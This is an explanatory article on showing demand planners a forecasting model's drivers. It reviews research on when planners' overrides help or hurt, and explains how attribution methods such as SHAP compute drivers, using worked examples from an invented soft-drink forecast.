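# Showing planners a model's top drivers: effects on overrides and decision quality

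## How a planner, a forecasting model and a list of drivers work together

In demand planning, a company estimates how much of each product its customers will buy so that it can decide what to make, order and ship. Usually, software first produces an estimate from past sales and other data, and then a demand planner reviews the estimate and may change it. Most organisations work this way, according to the research that Feddersen (2024) reviews in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*.

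The baseline forecast is the number the model produces, and an override is a planner's change to that number. Many planning tools now also show the forecast's drivers. A driver is an input, such as a promotion or a holiday, together with the amount by which it moved one particular forecast. The driver panel is the part of the screen that lists the largest drivers. Software companies sell the panel on the promise that planners who understand a forecast will make better decisions. This is hard to achieve because the panel has to encourage overrides when the model is wrong and discourage them when it is right.

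### One week, from data to outcome

In this invented example, a drinks company forecasts the weekly sales of one soft drink. Its software holds past sales, prices, and calendars of promotions and public holidays. Real systems can use much more data. Rožanec and Mladenić (2021), in *Semantic XAI for contextualized demand forecasting explanations*, describe a manufacturer's system whose inputs include planned sales, past demand, gross domestic product and unemployment.

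The model uses these data to calculate a baseline forecast of 1,400 cases for the coming week. The driver panel splits this forecast into an average level of 1,000 cases, plus 275 for a promotion and 125 for a holiday.

The planner then reviews the forecast. She looks after several hundred products, so she spends about a minute on the drink. The weather looks good and 1,400 feels low to her, so she changes it to 1,500. This change is called an override. The software subtracts the 300 cases already in the warehouse, and the company orders 1,200. (Real systems also add a safety stock, which this example leaves out.) A week later, customers have bought 1,380 cases. The baseline forecast missed by 20 and the planner's number by 120, and the company has 120 cases left over. The sales figure is added to the history, and the model runs again.

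In a factory the same mistake would spread further, since raw-material purchases and production schedules also follow from the demand forecast.

Managers sometimes override a forecast for reasons other than improving its accuracy. Feddersen's review lists motives such as showing that they have looked at the forecast, signalling competence, keeping their forecasting skills in practice in case the system fails, and pleasing colleagues. A list of drivers is unlikely to have much effect on any of these motives.

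### The broken leg

The classic reason for letting people change a model's forecast comes from Paul Meehl's 1954 comparison of clinical and statistical prediction. In Feddersen's retelling, a model predicts whether a person will go to the cinema. The model may be accurate on average, but anyone who knows that this person has just broken a leg can do better, because the person will stay at home. The broken leg is an example of private information, which is relevant information that the planner has and the model lacks. Feddersen's examples from forecasting are a supply shortage, a recent change of trend and a planned promotion.

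The argument holds only if the model lacks the information. If the forecast already includes the promotion and the planner adds cases for it, the company counts the promotion twice, which researchers call double counting. A planner who knows about the promotion but sees only "1,400" can't tell whether to add anything. Seeing "promotion +275" lets the planner check what the forecast already includes. This is probably the simplest argument for a driver panel, and it doesn't depend on a theory of trust.

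Planners also have a more practical reason to override the forecast. They are held responsible for empty shelves and late deliveries, and Supply Chain Management Review's *Opening the “Black Box”* (2023) doubts that their managers would accept "the AI decided" as an excuse. The same article notes that if planners step in too often, or wrongly, little of the new system's benefit remains.

### Bars, waterfalls and sentences

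Driver panels come in a few forms. A waterfall chart starts at an average level and adds or subtracts one driver at a time until it reaches the forecast. For the soft drink it would climb from 1,000 to 1,275 to 1,400. Anaplan, a maker of planning software, gives a fuller example in its documentation, a forecast for an air conditioner in January 2026:

| Component | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Average forecast | 14,511.51 |
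| Linear trend | +27,793.33 |
| Related data series "220000000002" | +18,172.56 |
| Demand in the previous period | +9,729.84 |
| Yearly seasonality | +8,033.39 |
| Minimum temperature | +418.32 |
| Downward trend | −532.90 |
| Forecast | 78,126.05 |

The figures add up exactly because the software shows any adjustment to the model's raw output, such as changing a negative forecast to zero, on a separate line. Anaplan calls the average forecast, where the chart starts, the "baseline". This is different from the baseline forecast, which is the finished 78,126. The second-largest driver in this example has a twelve-digit number for a name, so planners can't check it against what they know of the market until someone gives it a proper label.

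Ranked bars look simpler but are easier to misread. In Anaplan's version, each bar shows the average size of an input's effect across all periods, ignoring direction. The bars do not add up to any forecast, and an input near the top may have almost no net effect if it raises the forecast about as often as it lowers it. Minimum temperature has an average impact of 5,310 in the ranking but contributed only 418 in January, so reading the bars as an explanation of January would overstate its effect nearly thirteenfold. Strictly, these bars do not show drivers, because a driver belongs to one particular forecast. Other tools rank the drivers of a single week, and for the soft drink that would put the promotion's 275 above the holiday's 125.

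The display can also depend on which algorithm produced the forecast. Workday's *Concept* page on forecast explanations in its Adaptive Planning software describes a contribution chart for some statistical methods and one neural network. For LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, it describes only a chart of impact percentages.

In the newest form, a language model turns the driver values into a sentence such as "The forecast is 400 cases above the usual level, mostly because of the promotion." *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) explains the appeal with the example of a household's electricity use. The raw output of a feature attribution method, which divides a model's output among its inputs, might read "lag_1: +0.23, weekofyear: -0.15, holiday_count: +0.08". Few homeowners would gather from this that last week's high consumption is pushing the forecast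 up.

Lukassen and colleagues had three language models write 660 short explanations of electricity forecasts, some with driver values in the prompt and some without. Two language models graded them on a five-point scale. For forecasts from machine-learning models, the average grade was 4.28 with drivers and 4.24 without. No human readers took part, and all the explanations concerned three weeks in one French household, so the grades are evidence of how the explanations read but not of whether they help anyone. They are still a reason for caution, because an explanation written without driver values can read about as well as one written with them.

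Some generated text covers topics other than drivers. SAP offers planners a summary of which algorithm its software chose, why, and how they might improve the results. *Integrating AI and Ensemble Forecasting* (Venkatachalam, 2025) describes a system for a car manufacturer with about 6,000 spare parts in more than 90 countries. Language models write one account for technical staff, covering error measures, outliers and ways to improve the model, and another for business users, covering risks, revenue and next steps. The paper does not test whether planners make better decisions with the system.

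### Language models in Microsoft's supply chain

Microsoft has put such tools into daily use. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. Three of the paper's four authors work at Microsoft.

The planners manage the supply of servers to Microsoft's cloud data centres. They work from a demand plan, a list of the hardware that internal business groups want over the next year or so, and every month they must find out what has changed and why. This used to take about a week and involved data scientists, engineers and programme managers from several units. Now a tool compares the old plan with the new one and writes an email that lists each change, the person who made it and the input that led to it. It also flags possible errors for the planner to check. For example, the email might attribute a fall in the number of servers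 to a new generation of hardware that does the same work with fewer machines. Simchi-Levi and colleagues report that the whole analysis now takes minutes.

The other tool answers questions about the plan for shipping servers to data centres, such as what it would cost to deliver some hardware a week earlier. The language model translates the question into a small change in the optimisation model's code, the optimisation software runs again to work out the answer, and the language model puts the result into words. The deployed version uses GPT-4 and is around 90% accurate. Simchi-Levi and colleagues estimate that it saves planners about 23% of the time they spend investigating these shipping decisions.

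These are the company's own figures, and all of them except accuracy measure time. They don't show whether the planners' decisions improved, and 90% accuracy means that roughly one answer in ten is wrong. Unlike driver panels, which explain how a model arrived at a forecast, the emails explain why this month's plan differs from last month's.

The two tools match what planners elsewhere ask for. In *Towards Trustworthy AI in Demand Planning*, Zhu, Christensen and colleagues interviewed demand planners and found that they want to know why a model made a prediction and how the prediction would change if an input changed. A driver panel answers the first question but not the second, although its list of pluses and minuses can make it seem to answer both.

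### Accepting and overriding, rightly and wrongly

A planner can accept or override a forecast, and the forecast can be right or wrong, which gives four cases.

| | Planner accepts the number | Planner overrides the number |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right** | Justified acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **Model is wrong** | Over-reliance | Justified override |

Over-reliance means accepting the model's number when the planner should have changed it, and under-reliance means changing the number when the planner should have kept it. The planner who typed 1,500 in a week that sold 1,380 under-relied on the model.

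The table simplifies real planning. Almost no forecast is exactly right, so "right" has to mean something like "close enough that a change would not have led to a better order". A planner can also be justified in overriding a forecast and still choose a bad number. If the drink sells 1,200 cases, the baseline forecast of 1,400 was too high, but a planner who raised it to 1,500 increased the error.

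Even so, the table shows that a driver panel that simply makes planners override less will reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance at the same time. Whether the company gains depends on how often and how badly the model is wrong, and on how good the planners' corrections are, so the number of overrides is not enough to judge a panel.

### Where the error sits

A list of drivers could help more with some causes of model error than with others.

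Suppose the retailer cancelled the promotion on Friday and nobody updated the calendar, so the model has a *wrong input*. The panel could be very useful here, because the line "promotion +275" shows both the outdated assumption and the size of its effect. A planner who has heard of the cancellation would subtract 275 cases from 1,400 and get 1,125. Whether the model itself would have produced 1,125 without the promotion depends on how the software calculates drivers, but 1,125 is almost certainly a better order than 1,400. The line looks normal to anyone who doesn't know about the cancellation.

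Now suppose that the promotion goes ahead, and that a supermarket chain has also told the sales team it will take an extra 300 cases to stock up before it moves warehouses. The model has no data on this order, so this is a *missing input*, the broken leg. The panel cannot show the order, but the planner may notice that it is absent. She sees an average level, a promotion, a holiday and nothing about the chain, and concludes that she should add 300 cases. That inference is safe only if the panel lists everything. A panel that shows only the top few drivers may leave out a small one, and an order that reached the model through another field, such as advance bookings, could already be included in the average level. Adding 300 would then count the order twice.

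The hardest case is a *wrongly learned relationship*. Every input is accurate, including the promotion calendar, but the model adds only 275 cases for a type of promotion that usually sells about 500 extra, so the forecast is about 225 cases too low. A panel at least shows the planner the 275, so she can dispute it, which she couldn't do if she saw only the forecast of 1,400. But the 275 looks no different from a correct figure. To object, she needs a better estimate than the model's of how much the promotion will add to sales, drawn from memory or past records.

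In all of these cases, the planner has to compare what the panel shows with information the panel doesn't provide. This also relies on the drivers describing what the model really computes, which a company has to check separately.

### What people expect drivers to do

Some people expect a list of drivers to expose a model's errors. Rožanec and Mladenić write that explanations help planners recognise bias in a model and see how to improve it. Cases like the cancelled promotion support their view. If they are right, planners who see the drivers will override bad forecasts they would otherwise have accepted, and will leave good forecasts alone.

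Vendors tend to expect a list of drivers to persuade planners to accept the forecast. SAS's webinar announcement, *Explainable AI for Consumer Goods and Retail Demand Forecasting*, claims that showing what drives demand builds trust and reduces the need for overrides. Feddersen cites earlier research with a similar idea, that transparency raises trust and so prevents unnecessary adjustments. But this kind of trust doesn't depend on whether the forecast is right. A planner convinced by the breakdown of the 1,400 will accept it as readily in the week of the cancelled promotion as in a good week.

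The opposite worry is that drivers invite needless changes, because a breakdown gives the planner several numbers to dispute instead of one. The planners whom Zhu and colleagues interviewed already had hunches about what drives demand and were looking for ways to confirm or reject them. Drivers could help them find a real error in the forecast. But Feddersen's review also describes experiments in which people saw patterns in random fluctuations and projected them into the future. A planner who remembers that the drink sold unusually well last holiday might raise the line marked "+125", even though last year's good week may have been luck.

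## Measuring what overrides are worth

When planners override less after a company adds a driver panel, forecasts improve only if the overrides they stopped making would have made the forecasts worse. The company therefore has to know how much its current overrides improve or worsen forecasts before it adds the panel.

The calculation needs the baseline forecast, the planner's number and the actual sales for each product and week, so the software must keep the baseline forecast after the planner types over it.

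### Four overrides, scored

Forecast value added is the error of the baseline forecast minus the error of the forecast after the override, where error is the absolute difference between forecast and actual sales. A positive result means the override helped.

Suppose the drinks company's baseline forecast is 1,400 cases, the planner changes it to 1,600, and customers buy 1,450. The baseline forecast missed by 50 and the planner's number by 150, so forecast value added is 50 − 150 = −100 cases. The table adds three more invented item-weeks, each covering one product in one week.

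| Product | Baseline | Override | Actual sales | Baseline error | Override error | Forecast value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft drink | 1,400 | 1,600 | 1,450 | 50 | 150 | −100 |
| Iced tea | 900 | 600 | 580 | 320 | 20 | +300 |
| Lemonade | 700 | 750 | 690 | 10 | 60 | −50 |
| Tonic water | 500 | 630 | 510 | 10 | 120 | −110 |
| Average | | | | 97.5 | 87.5 | +10 |

The overrides removed an average of 10 cases of error per item-week, but three of the four made the forecast worse. The whole gain came from the iced tea override, which the planner made after hearing that a retailer had cancelled a promotion. If the company had kept only that override, average forecast value added would have been 75 cases instead of 10. A manager who saw only the 10-case average would probably leave the process unchanged.

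The measured value of overrides also depends on how the results are summarized. Only a quarter of these overrides helped, but together they cut the average squared error, a common measure that gives large misses more weight, by 61% because they prevented one very large miss. A company should look at the individual results and sort them by direction, size and type of product before it trusts any average. It should also count the planners' hours, since adjusting forecasts takes time and effort, as the textbook chapter *Human judgment* notes.

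### Accuracy and profit

Forecast value added counts a case too many and a case too few as equally bad, but they rarely cost the same. In the soft drink example, assume the company stocks exactly what the forecast says, loses €6 of profit on every case it can't supply, and pays €1 to store every case left over. The baseline forecast would have left it 50 cases short, at a cost of €300. The override left it with 150 cases too many, at a cost of €150. The override therefore cost half as much even though its error was three times as large. If the drink spoiled quickly and each leftover case cost €4, the override would have cost €600 and the baseline forecast would have been the better choice.

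Many planners seem to think this way. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) cites a survey in which 63.9% of forecasters considered a forecast that is too low more costly than one that is too high. The paper also reports a laboratory experiment on service-level targets, which set how reliably a company should be able to meet demand from stock. The 313 participants, over 85% of them experienced forecasters, tended to forecast too high when the target was high, particularly during promotions.

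This is a problem if the software adds a safety stock afterwards, because the company then pays for the same protection twice. A negative forecast value added can therefore come from a planner who sensibly avoided an empty shelf or from one who duplicated the safety stock. The company has to trace the override's effect on the order and the profit to tell which happened.

### What company records show

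*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled around 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies and analysed them in the same way. Overrides typically improved accuracy and reduced bias (the tendency to forecast too high or too low) for only just over half of the products. Results varied between datasets. Fahimnia and colleagues, citing a 2023 version of the analysis, give a range of 16.5% to 84.4% for improvements in forecast value added, presumably the share of products that improved. That range is too wide for a company to use the average as an estimate of its own planners' skill.

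Direction is a better guide to whether an override helps. Upward overrides were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward ones typically improved it, particularly when they were large. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) had found a similar pattern in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, which examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. Overrides increased accuracy on average in three of the companies. Larger overrides tended to help, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy. A plausible reason is that planners need definite news to change a forecast by half, but can change it by 3% on a hunch. Planners also moved the forecast in the wrong direction more often when they raised it, which Fildes and colleagues attribute to a general bias towards optimism.

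Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of private information, which is the usual justification for overrides. Planners seemed to react to irrelevant or uninformative cues. Fildes and Goodwin gave a large error in the previous forecast as an example in *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, a 2024 conference talk on the same data. If rain kept customers at home last week and the drink sold badly, a planner may cut this week's forecast even though the rain has passed.

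Those pooled studies provide little evidence about how planners treat newer machine-learning forecasts. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examined these at a large European retailer, using 30 million forecasts from 2019, each for one product in one store on one day. It used separate sets of statistical models to identify which forecasts planners changed and which changes helped. Price, freshness and discounts were important factors in the planners' choices. On average, their changes did not improve accuracy. Large increases were common and often inaccurate, while large decreases were rarer and generally more accurate.

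KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, an article from the university where two of the researchers worked, reports that planners changed roughly 5% of the forecasts and that half of their changes were improvements. In the article, Khosrowabadi says planners tended to overcompensate for effects, such as weather or a discount, that were already included in the system's forecast. Showing planners a line such as "promotion +275" might prevent this double counting. Hoberg says that when planners have information unavailable to the system, such as a local event or a competitor's action, the chance of a better forecast rises to more than 70%. So planners' private information seems valuable, but they often override without it.

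A company's override record can also change when it replaces its model. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was moving from a traditional forecasting model to an AI-based one. People reacted more strongly to errors from the AI system than to similar errors from a traditional one. They made larger overrides when the AI system performed poorly and smaller ones as the algorithm improved. A company that measures overrides under its old model, then introduces the driver panel and a new model together, will struggle to tell which of the two changed the planners' behaviour.

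### Subtracting the planners' habits

If planners' forecasts are consistently too high or too low, a company can correct them statistically, which analysts call debiasing. The simplest way is to calculate the average error in the planners' past forecasts and subtract it from new ones.

All four overrides in the table were too high, by 150, 20, 60 and 120 cases, or 87.5 on average. Subtracting 87.5 from each leaves errors of 62.5, 67.5, 27.5 and 32.5. The average error falls to 47.5 cases, about half that of either the baseline forecasts or the raw overrides. This overstates how well the method works, because the correction is estimated from the same four weeks used to test it. A real company would estimate it from past weeks and apply it to future ones, when the planners' habits may have changed. The correction also more than triples the error on the iced tea, the only forecast the planner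 had improved.

Fildes and colleagues report that a debiasing procedure improved the overridden forecasts in their pooled data. Other methods combine the planner's forecast with the model's. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* describes a laboratory experiment and a field study of a method in which the algorithm learns, over repeated rounds, how much weight to give human judgement. This method was more accurate than ordinary overrides and than statistical correction of human judgement.

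Debiasing is a simpler alternative to a driver panel because it doesn't require planners to read or understand anything. A company that hopes a panel will correct planners' optimism should check how much of the gain it could get by subtracting the bias from their forecasts. But planners who discover that the software takes 88 cases off their forecasts may start adding 88 to compensate.

### How the log can mislead

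A log of past overrides is the natural place to start, but it can give the wrong answer even when every entry is correct.

Planners choose which forecasts to change, so comparing the errors on overridden forecasts with the errors on untouched ones can mislead. At the grocery retailer, planners paid particular attention to expensive, fresh and discounted products. If those products are also the hardest to forecast, the overridden forecasts will have larger errors even if every override helped. This is called selection bias. Forecast value added avoids this particular mistake because it compares two forecasts for the same product in the same week, but it still covers only the products that planners picked. A driver panel may lead them to pick different products, and the log contains no overrides for those.

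The other reason is that an override can change the outcome used to judge it. Suppose the baseline forecast is 1,400 cases and the planner lowers it to 1,200. The company therefore stocks only 1,200 cases and sells out, although customers would have bought 1,400. Recorded sales are 1,200, so the planner's error is zero, the baseline error is 200, and forecast value added is +200. Measured against demand, it is −200. Some of the apparent accuracy of downward overrides could come from this effect, at least where a company orders straight from the forecast and records sales instead of demand.

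Price overrides are even harder to evaluate. If a manager cuts a price from €10 to €8, the company learns how many customers buy at €8 but not how many would have bought at €10.

Overrides can also prevent rare, large errors, and preventing one can be worth more than years of small adjustments. A log from a year without such an error can therefore understate the value of overrides. *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's study of managers at the fashion chain Zara, cites an algorithm that priced a textbook at $23 million and another failure that put thousands of products on sale for £0.01.

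Experiments deal with selection and altered outcomes by letting planners make overrides as usual, then carrying out only a random subset of them. The company can then compare products whose overrides were carried out with products whose overrides were not.

### Car parts and the value of gossip

An American car parts retailer ran such an experiment with Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha, who describe it in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020). The retailer's tool used data such as local car registrations, weather and sales histories to flag poorly selling parts for removal from particular stores. The merchants, the employees who decide what the stores stock, rejected more than half of the tool's recommendations.

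George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* describes the experiment. For 12 months, the retailer followed the merchants' overrides for more than 30,000 products in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The stores that followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable.

The average again combined gains and losses. Overrides raised profit by more than 23% for growth-stage products, meaning those new to the market, but reduced it for mature and declining products, which make up most car parts. Kesavan and Kushwaha think the gain came from what merchants hear from suppliers. A new part has no sales history for an algorithm to learn from. But while cars are under warranty, dealerships handle the repairs and buy the parts from manufacturers such as Bosch, so manufacturers know early which parts are selling. Merchants who talk to them can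 get information the algorithm lacks. The researchers' interviews confirmed that such conversations happen all the time, though the experiment did not directly test whether they produced the gain.

A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite result overall (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*). Merchants could change the demand forecast before an inventory algorithm used it, and their overrides raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with full automation.

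Neither experiment compared letting people change a model's inputs with letting them change its final decisions, and the two experiments also differed in their tools, products and tasks. They therefore don't establish that people should change only the inputs, though that may be right.

The web appendix to the later study covers 17,476 products and 24 merchants. Kesavan and colleagues ranked the products by the previous year's gross margin (unit sales times profit per unit) and divided them into ten equal groups. Overrides raised profit in the top three groups, reduced it in three of the lower groups (although the evidence for one of these is weak), and had no clear effect in the rest. The top fifth of products accounted for 97% of the total benefit. Among established products, merchants still overrode low-margin forecasts almost as often as high-margin ones (79% compared with 82%).

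In this experiment, the effect of overrides on profit also differed from their effect on accuracy. Overrides added significantly more profit for products from large suppliers than for those from small suppliers, but they did not measurably improve accuracy for either group.

### When private information outweighs noise

Kesavan and colleagues also work out how good private information has to be before an override improves a forecast. Let ε be the model's error, its forecast minus true demand, and let η be the merchant's change to that forecast. The error after the override is ε + η, and its variance, or scatter, is

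Var(ε + η) = Var(ε) + Var(η) + 2 Cov(ε, η).

Var(η) is the scatter that the merchants' own changes add, and it is never negative. The covariance, Cov(ε, η), measures whether the changes and the model's errors move together. It is negative when merchants tend to lower the forecasts that are too high and raise the ones that are too low. Overrides reduce the total scatter only if

Cov(ε, η) < −½ Var(η).

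A merchant can have real private information and still make the forecasts worse if guesswork about the size of each change adds more error than the information removes. In the experiment, however, the overrides reduced the variance overall. The merchants' changes added 2,361, but the covariance was −2,065, for a net effect of 2,361 − 2 × 2,065, or about −1,768. Their average change was only 0.32 units, so they were not simply shifting every forecast in the same direction.

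Kesavan and colleagues interpret this as merchants adding private information to the forecast. But a merchant with no news from suppliers would also produce a negative covariance if they had noticed that the model always overshoots on brake pads and undershoots on batteries. The company would gain in both cases, but if the merchant was correcting a consistent error, it could also fix the model.

The same condition helps explain why overrides have performed poorly elsewhere. A planner who reacts to last week's random error adds scatter but almost no useful covariance.

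### Blocking discounts at Zalando

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on price overrides at the online fashion retailer Zalando. Three of the paper's four authors work for the company.

Zalando's algorithm forecasts demand for each product at 15 possible discounts and then chooses a discount for each country. Category managers, who know a particular part of the fashion market, can override it only to lower a price. They may spot a trend that the data don't yet show, but each manager proposes the same discount for a product in every country and so ignores differences between countries that the algorithm takes into account.

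Zalando did not want to risk blocking good overrides at the start, so it ranked them by how much its own software predicted profit margin would differ between the human price and the algorithm's. The first experiment used only the worse half. It covered 32,897 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. Zalando randomly blocked overrides for some groups of similar products and let them through for others. Randomising whole groups made it less likely that shoppers would distort the result by switching from a full-price boot to a similar discounted one. The managers didn't know about the experiment, so they had no reason to change their behaviour.

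In the larger experiment, Zalando blocked overrides for 13 days, regardless of their predicted quality, across about 650,000 products in eight countries. The table shows how blocking affected products for which managers had proposed a discount.

| Overrides blocked | Units sold | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: worse half only | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Larger experiment: all | −39% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
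| Larger experiment: lower-ranked half | −27% | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Larger experiment: higher-ranked half | −50% | −51% | −32% |

The 237% can make a modest change look large because the base is small. Huelden and colleagues divide the change by the profit that the products would have made with the human prices, which was negative for one half of the sample and positive for the other. It is still clear enough that these discounts sold a lot of clothes and lost money.

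The larger experiment is more relevant to a company deciding about overrides in general. Blocking all of them had no statistically significant effect on profit, but that doesn't show they are worthless. In a simpler comparison in the paper's appendix, which leaves out sales from before the experiment, the loss from blocking was about 30% and borderline significant. Blocking the higher-ranked overrides cut profit by 32%, so those overrides clearly earned money.

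The ranking is probably the most useful result for other companies. Zalando's software could predict, before a discount took effect, which overrides were likely to be good. A company with a similar measure could accept the promising overrides and question the rest, whether or not it shows planners the model's drivers. But two weeks is a short test in fashion. Managers often discount a product because they expect to have too much left over, and the cost of unsold stock may not appear until the end of the season.

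### The missing comparison

None of these studies varied the explanation that planners received. The experiments compared carrying out an override with ignoring it, and the company records contain overrides that planners made with their existing screens. McKinley and colleagues come closest, but they compared reactions to AI and traditional systems. Telling someone that a forecast comes from AI does not explain how the system arrived at it.

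The studies show that overrides can raise or lower profit by several per cent, and that the product and the direction and size of the change partly predict which overrides help. They can't establish whether a list of drivers would remove the bad ones. Managers at Zalando told Huelden and colleagues that they distrusted the algorithm partly because they couldn't see how it worked, and that this led to overrides. This is a reason to try a driver panel, but the managers could be wrong, and Huelden and colleagues say the effect of the lack of transparency still needs to be measured. KLU's article also recommends helping planners understand the system, without testing whether that improves their overrides.

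A company can calculate beforehand how much a panel could improve or worsen accuracy. In the four item-weeks above, a panel that stopped every override would increase the average error by 10 cases per item-week. A panel that stopped only the three bad overrides would reduce it by 65 cases. If the panel made the planner doubt what she had heard about the iced tea and changed nothing else, the average error would rise by 75 cases.

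## Computing the drivers and checking that they describe the model

The line "promotion +275" can stop a planner from counting the promotion twice only if it describes the model correctly. The model produces the forecast of 1,400, and in most cases separate software then works out how much of it to credit to each input. The software can do this in several reasonable ways, which give different numbers.

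### Sharing out 400 cases

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used method, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP divides the difference between the forecast and a starting level among the model's inputs. It builds on Shapley values, an idea from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

The software needs to know what the model would forecast without some of its inputs. Suppose the drinks company's model gives these answers:

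| Promotion | Holiday | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1,000 |
| Yes | No | 1,200 |
| No | Yes | 1,050 |
| Yes | Yes | 1,400 |

The promotion alone adds 200 cases, and the holiday alone adds 50. Together they add 400, which is 150 more than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because people stock up for parties when the drink is cheap. Statisticians call this extra amount an interaction. Neither driver alone produces the 150 cases, so the method needs a rule for dividing them.

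SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the amount each input adds. If the promotion comes first, it adds 200 cases and the holiday then adds 200. If the holiday comes first, it adds 50 and the promotion then adds 350. The promotion gets (200 + 350) / 2 = 275 cases, and the holiday gets (200 + 50) / 2 = 125. Each driver receives its separate effect plus half of the interaction.

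For any number of inputs, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here φᵢ is the bar for input i, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the forecast when the model has only the inputs in the set S. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out input i. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, this share is always one half. The second bracket is the change in the forecast when input i is added to S.

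The number of sets doubles with each extra input, so 20 inputs require more than a million forecasts. Software therefore often estimates the bars from a sample or uses a shortcut for a particular kind of model, such as TreeSHAP for models built from decision trees. Bars estimated from a sample can change slightly from one run to the next.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a forecast as a sum of separate contributions, only this one has three properties. The bars and the starting level add up to the forecast. An absent input gets a bar of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other inputs, its bar does not shrink. None of these properties guarantees that subtracting a bar gives the forecast without that input.

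### Subtracting a cancelled promotion

Suppose the retailer cancels the promotion but the holiday goes ahead. The planner sees "promotion +275", subtracts it from 1,400 and gets 1,125. If she switched the promotion off and ran the model again, she would get 1,050.

Her figure is 75 cases too high because the promotion's bar contains only half of its interaction with the holiday. Removing the promotion removes the whole interaction, but the other 75 cases are in the holiday's bar, which she has no reason to adjust. The panel shows no sign of the error because every bar is correct by SHAP's rules and the total matches the forecast exactly.

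The planner moved the forecast in the right direction, but the bars don't guarantee that either. Suppose the panel shows "price +100" because the drink costs €8 this week instead of the usual €10. The bar compares only those two prices, so it could be the same whether the model predicts that a further cut to €7 would raise sales or lower them. The model might predict lower sales if it has learned that very cheap drinks sell badly.

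In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this problem for SHAP and similar methods whose bars add up to the forecast. If the model is reasonably flexible, as most neural networks are, a person who sees only the bars can't be sure of predicting its response to a change in an input any better than by random guessing. As an example of the mistake, the paper cites researchers who took near-zero Shapley values for some clinical-trial entry rules as evidence that those rules had no effect.

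The theorem describes the worst case among all the models that could have produced the same bars. It doesn't apply to simple linear models, and it is more relevant to inputs that can take many values, such as a price, than to yes-or-no inputs, such as a promotion. But the methods also did poorly in tests on eight standard datasets. As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest changing the input and running the model again.

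A panel can't replace these reruns by showing the effect of removing each driver, because those effects don't add up. Removing the promotion lowers the forecast by 350 and removing the holiday lowers it by 200, for a total of 550, but the two drivers together account for only 400. Unless its model has no interactions, the company has to choose between bars that add up to the drivers' combined effect and bars that planners can subtract from the forecast to see what it would be without one driver.

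### Fixed orders and sums of parts

The software can also reveal the inputs in one fixed order, rather than averaging over all orders, and record how the forecast changes at each step. The promotion then gets 200 cases if it comes first and 350 if it comes last. Each bar is easy to check because it is the difference between two forecasts. If the promotion comes last and is later cancelled, the planner can safely subtract its bar from the forecast. But the holiday's bar is then only 50 cases, and subtracting that would be wrong if the holiday had dropped out of the calendar instead.

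*Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (Gosiewska and Biecek, 2019) proves that Shapley values are the average of these fixed-order results. It also shows how much the order can matter, using a model that predicts survival on the *Titanic*. For a two-year-old boy in second class, the model predicts a 96% chance of survival. Second class lowers his chances by 7 percentage points if ticket class comes before age, but raises them by 48 points if age comes first. A reader would therefore draw opposite conclusions about second class from the same prediction.

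Gosiewska and Biecek propose showing large interactions as separate bars. They report that about 71% of the explanations for 5,600 predictions from 28 datasets contained one. The counts in their tables come to only about 36%, or 51% for random forests, which combine many decision trees. Some of the interactions appeared in models that can't contain any, which they attribute to correlated inputs. Even the lower figures are high enough that a company should check for interactions before it tells planners to subtract a bar.

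The remaining option is a model that is already a sum of parts. Prophet, an open-source forecasting tool from Facebook, normally forecasts by adding a trend, seasonal patterns and holiday effects. These parts are the drivers, so the company needs no attribution method, and the order in which they are added makes no difference. If a holiday is cancelled, a planner can subtract its effect and get exactly what the model would have forecast without it.

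But a plain sum can't represent the interaction. With effects of 200 and 50, it would forecast 1,250 cases for a holiday week with a promotion, 150 fewer than the more flexible model. The company could add a separate effect for weeks that have both, and the panel would show "promotion +200, holiday +50, promotion in a holiday week +150". If the retailer cancelled the promotion, the planner would remove both lines that mention it and get the correct 1,050. This works for a few known combinations, but a model with hundreds of them wouldn't fit on a screen.

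### Compared with which week?

So far, each bar has shown a comparison with an ordinary week, which has no promotion and no holiday. Many tools compare with an average week instead. Suppose 20% of weeks have a promotion and 10% have a holiday, and every holiday week also has a promotion. The average forecast is then 1,060 cases. Starting from that average, SHAP in its usual form attributes 220 cases to the promotion and 120 to the holiday.

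Using an average week as the starting level also produces confusing bars in weeks with no promotion or holiday. The forecast for such a week is 1,000, and the panel shows the promotion at about −48. The bar is correct, because the absence of a promotion lowers the forecast relative to an average week. But a planner could easily read it as a prediction that a promotion would reduce sales. An ordinary week without a promotion is probably a better starting level for planners, since the promotion's bar is then zero when there is no promotion.

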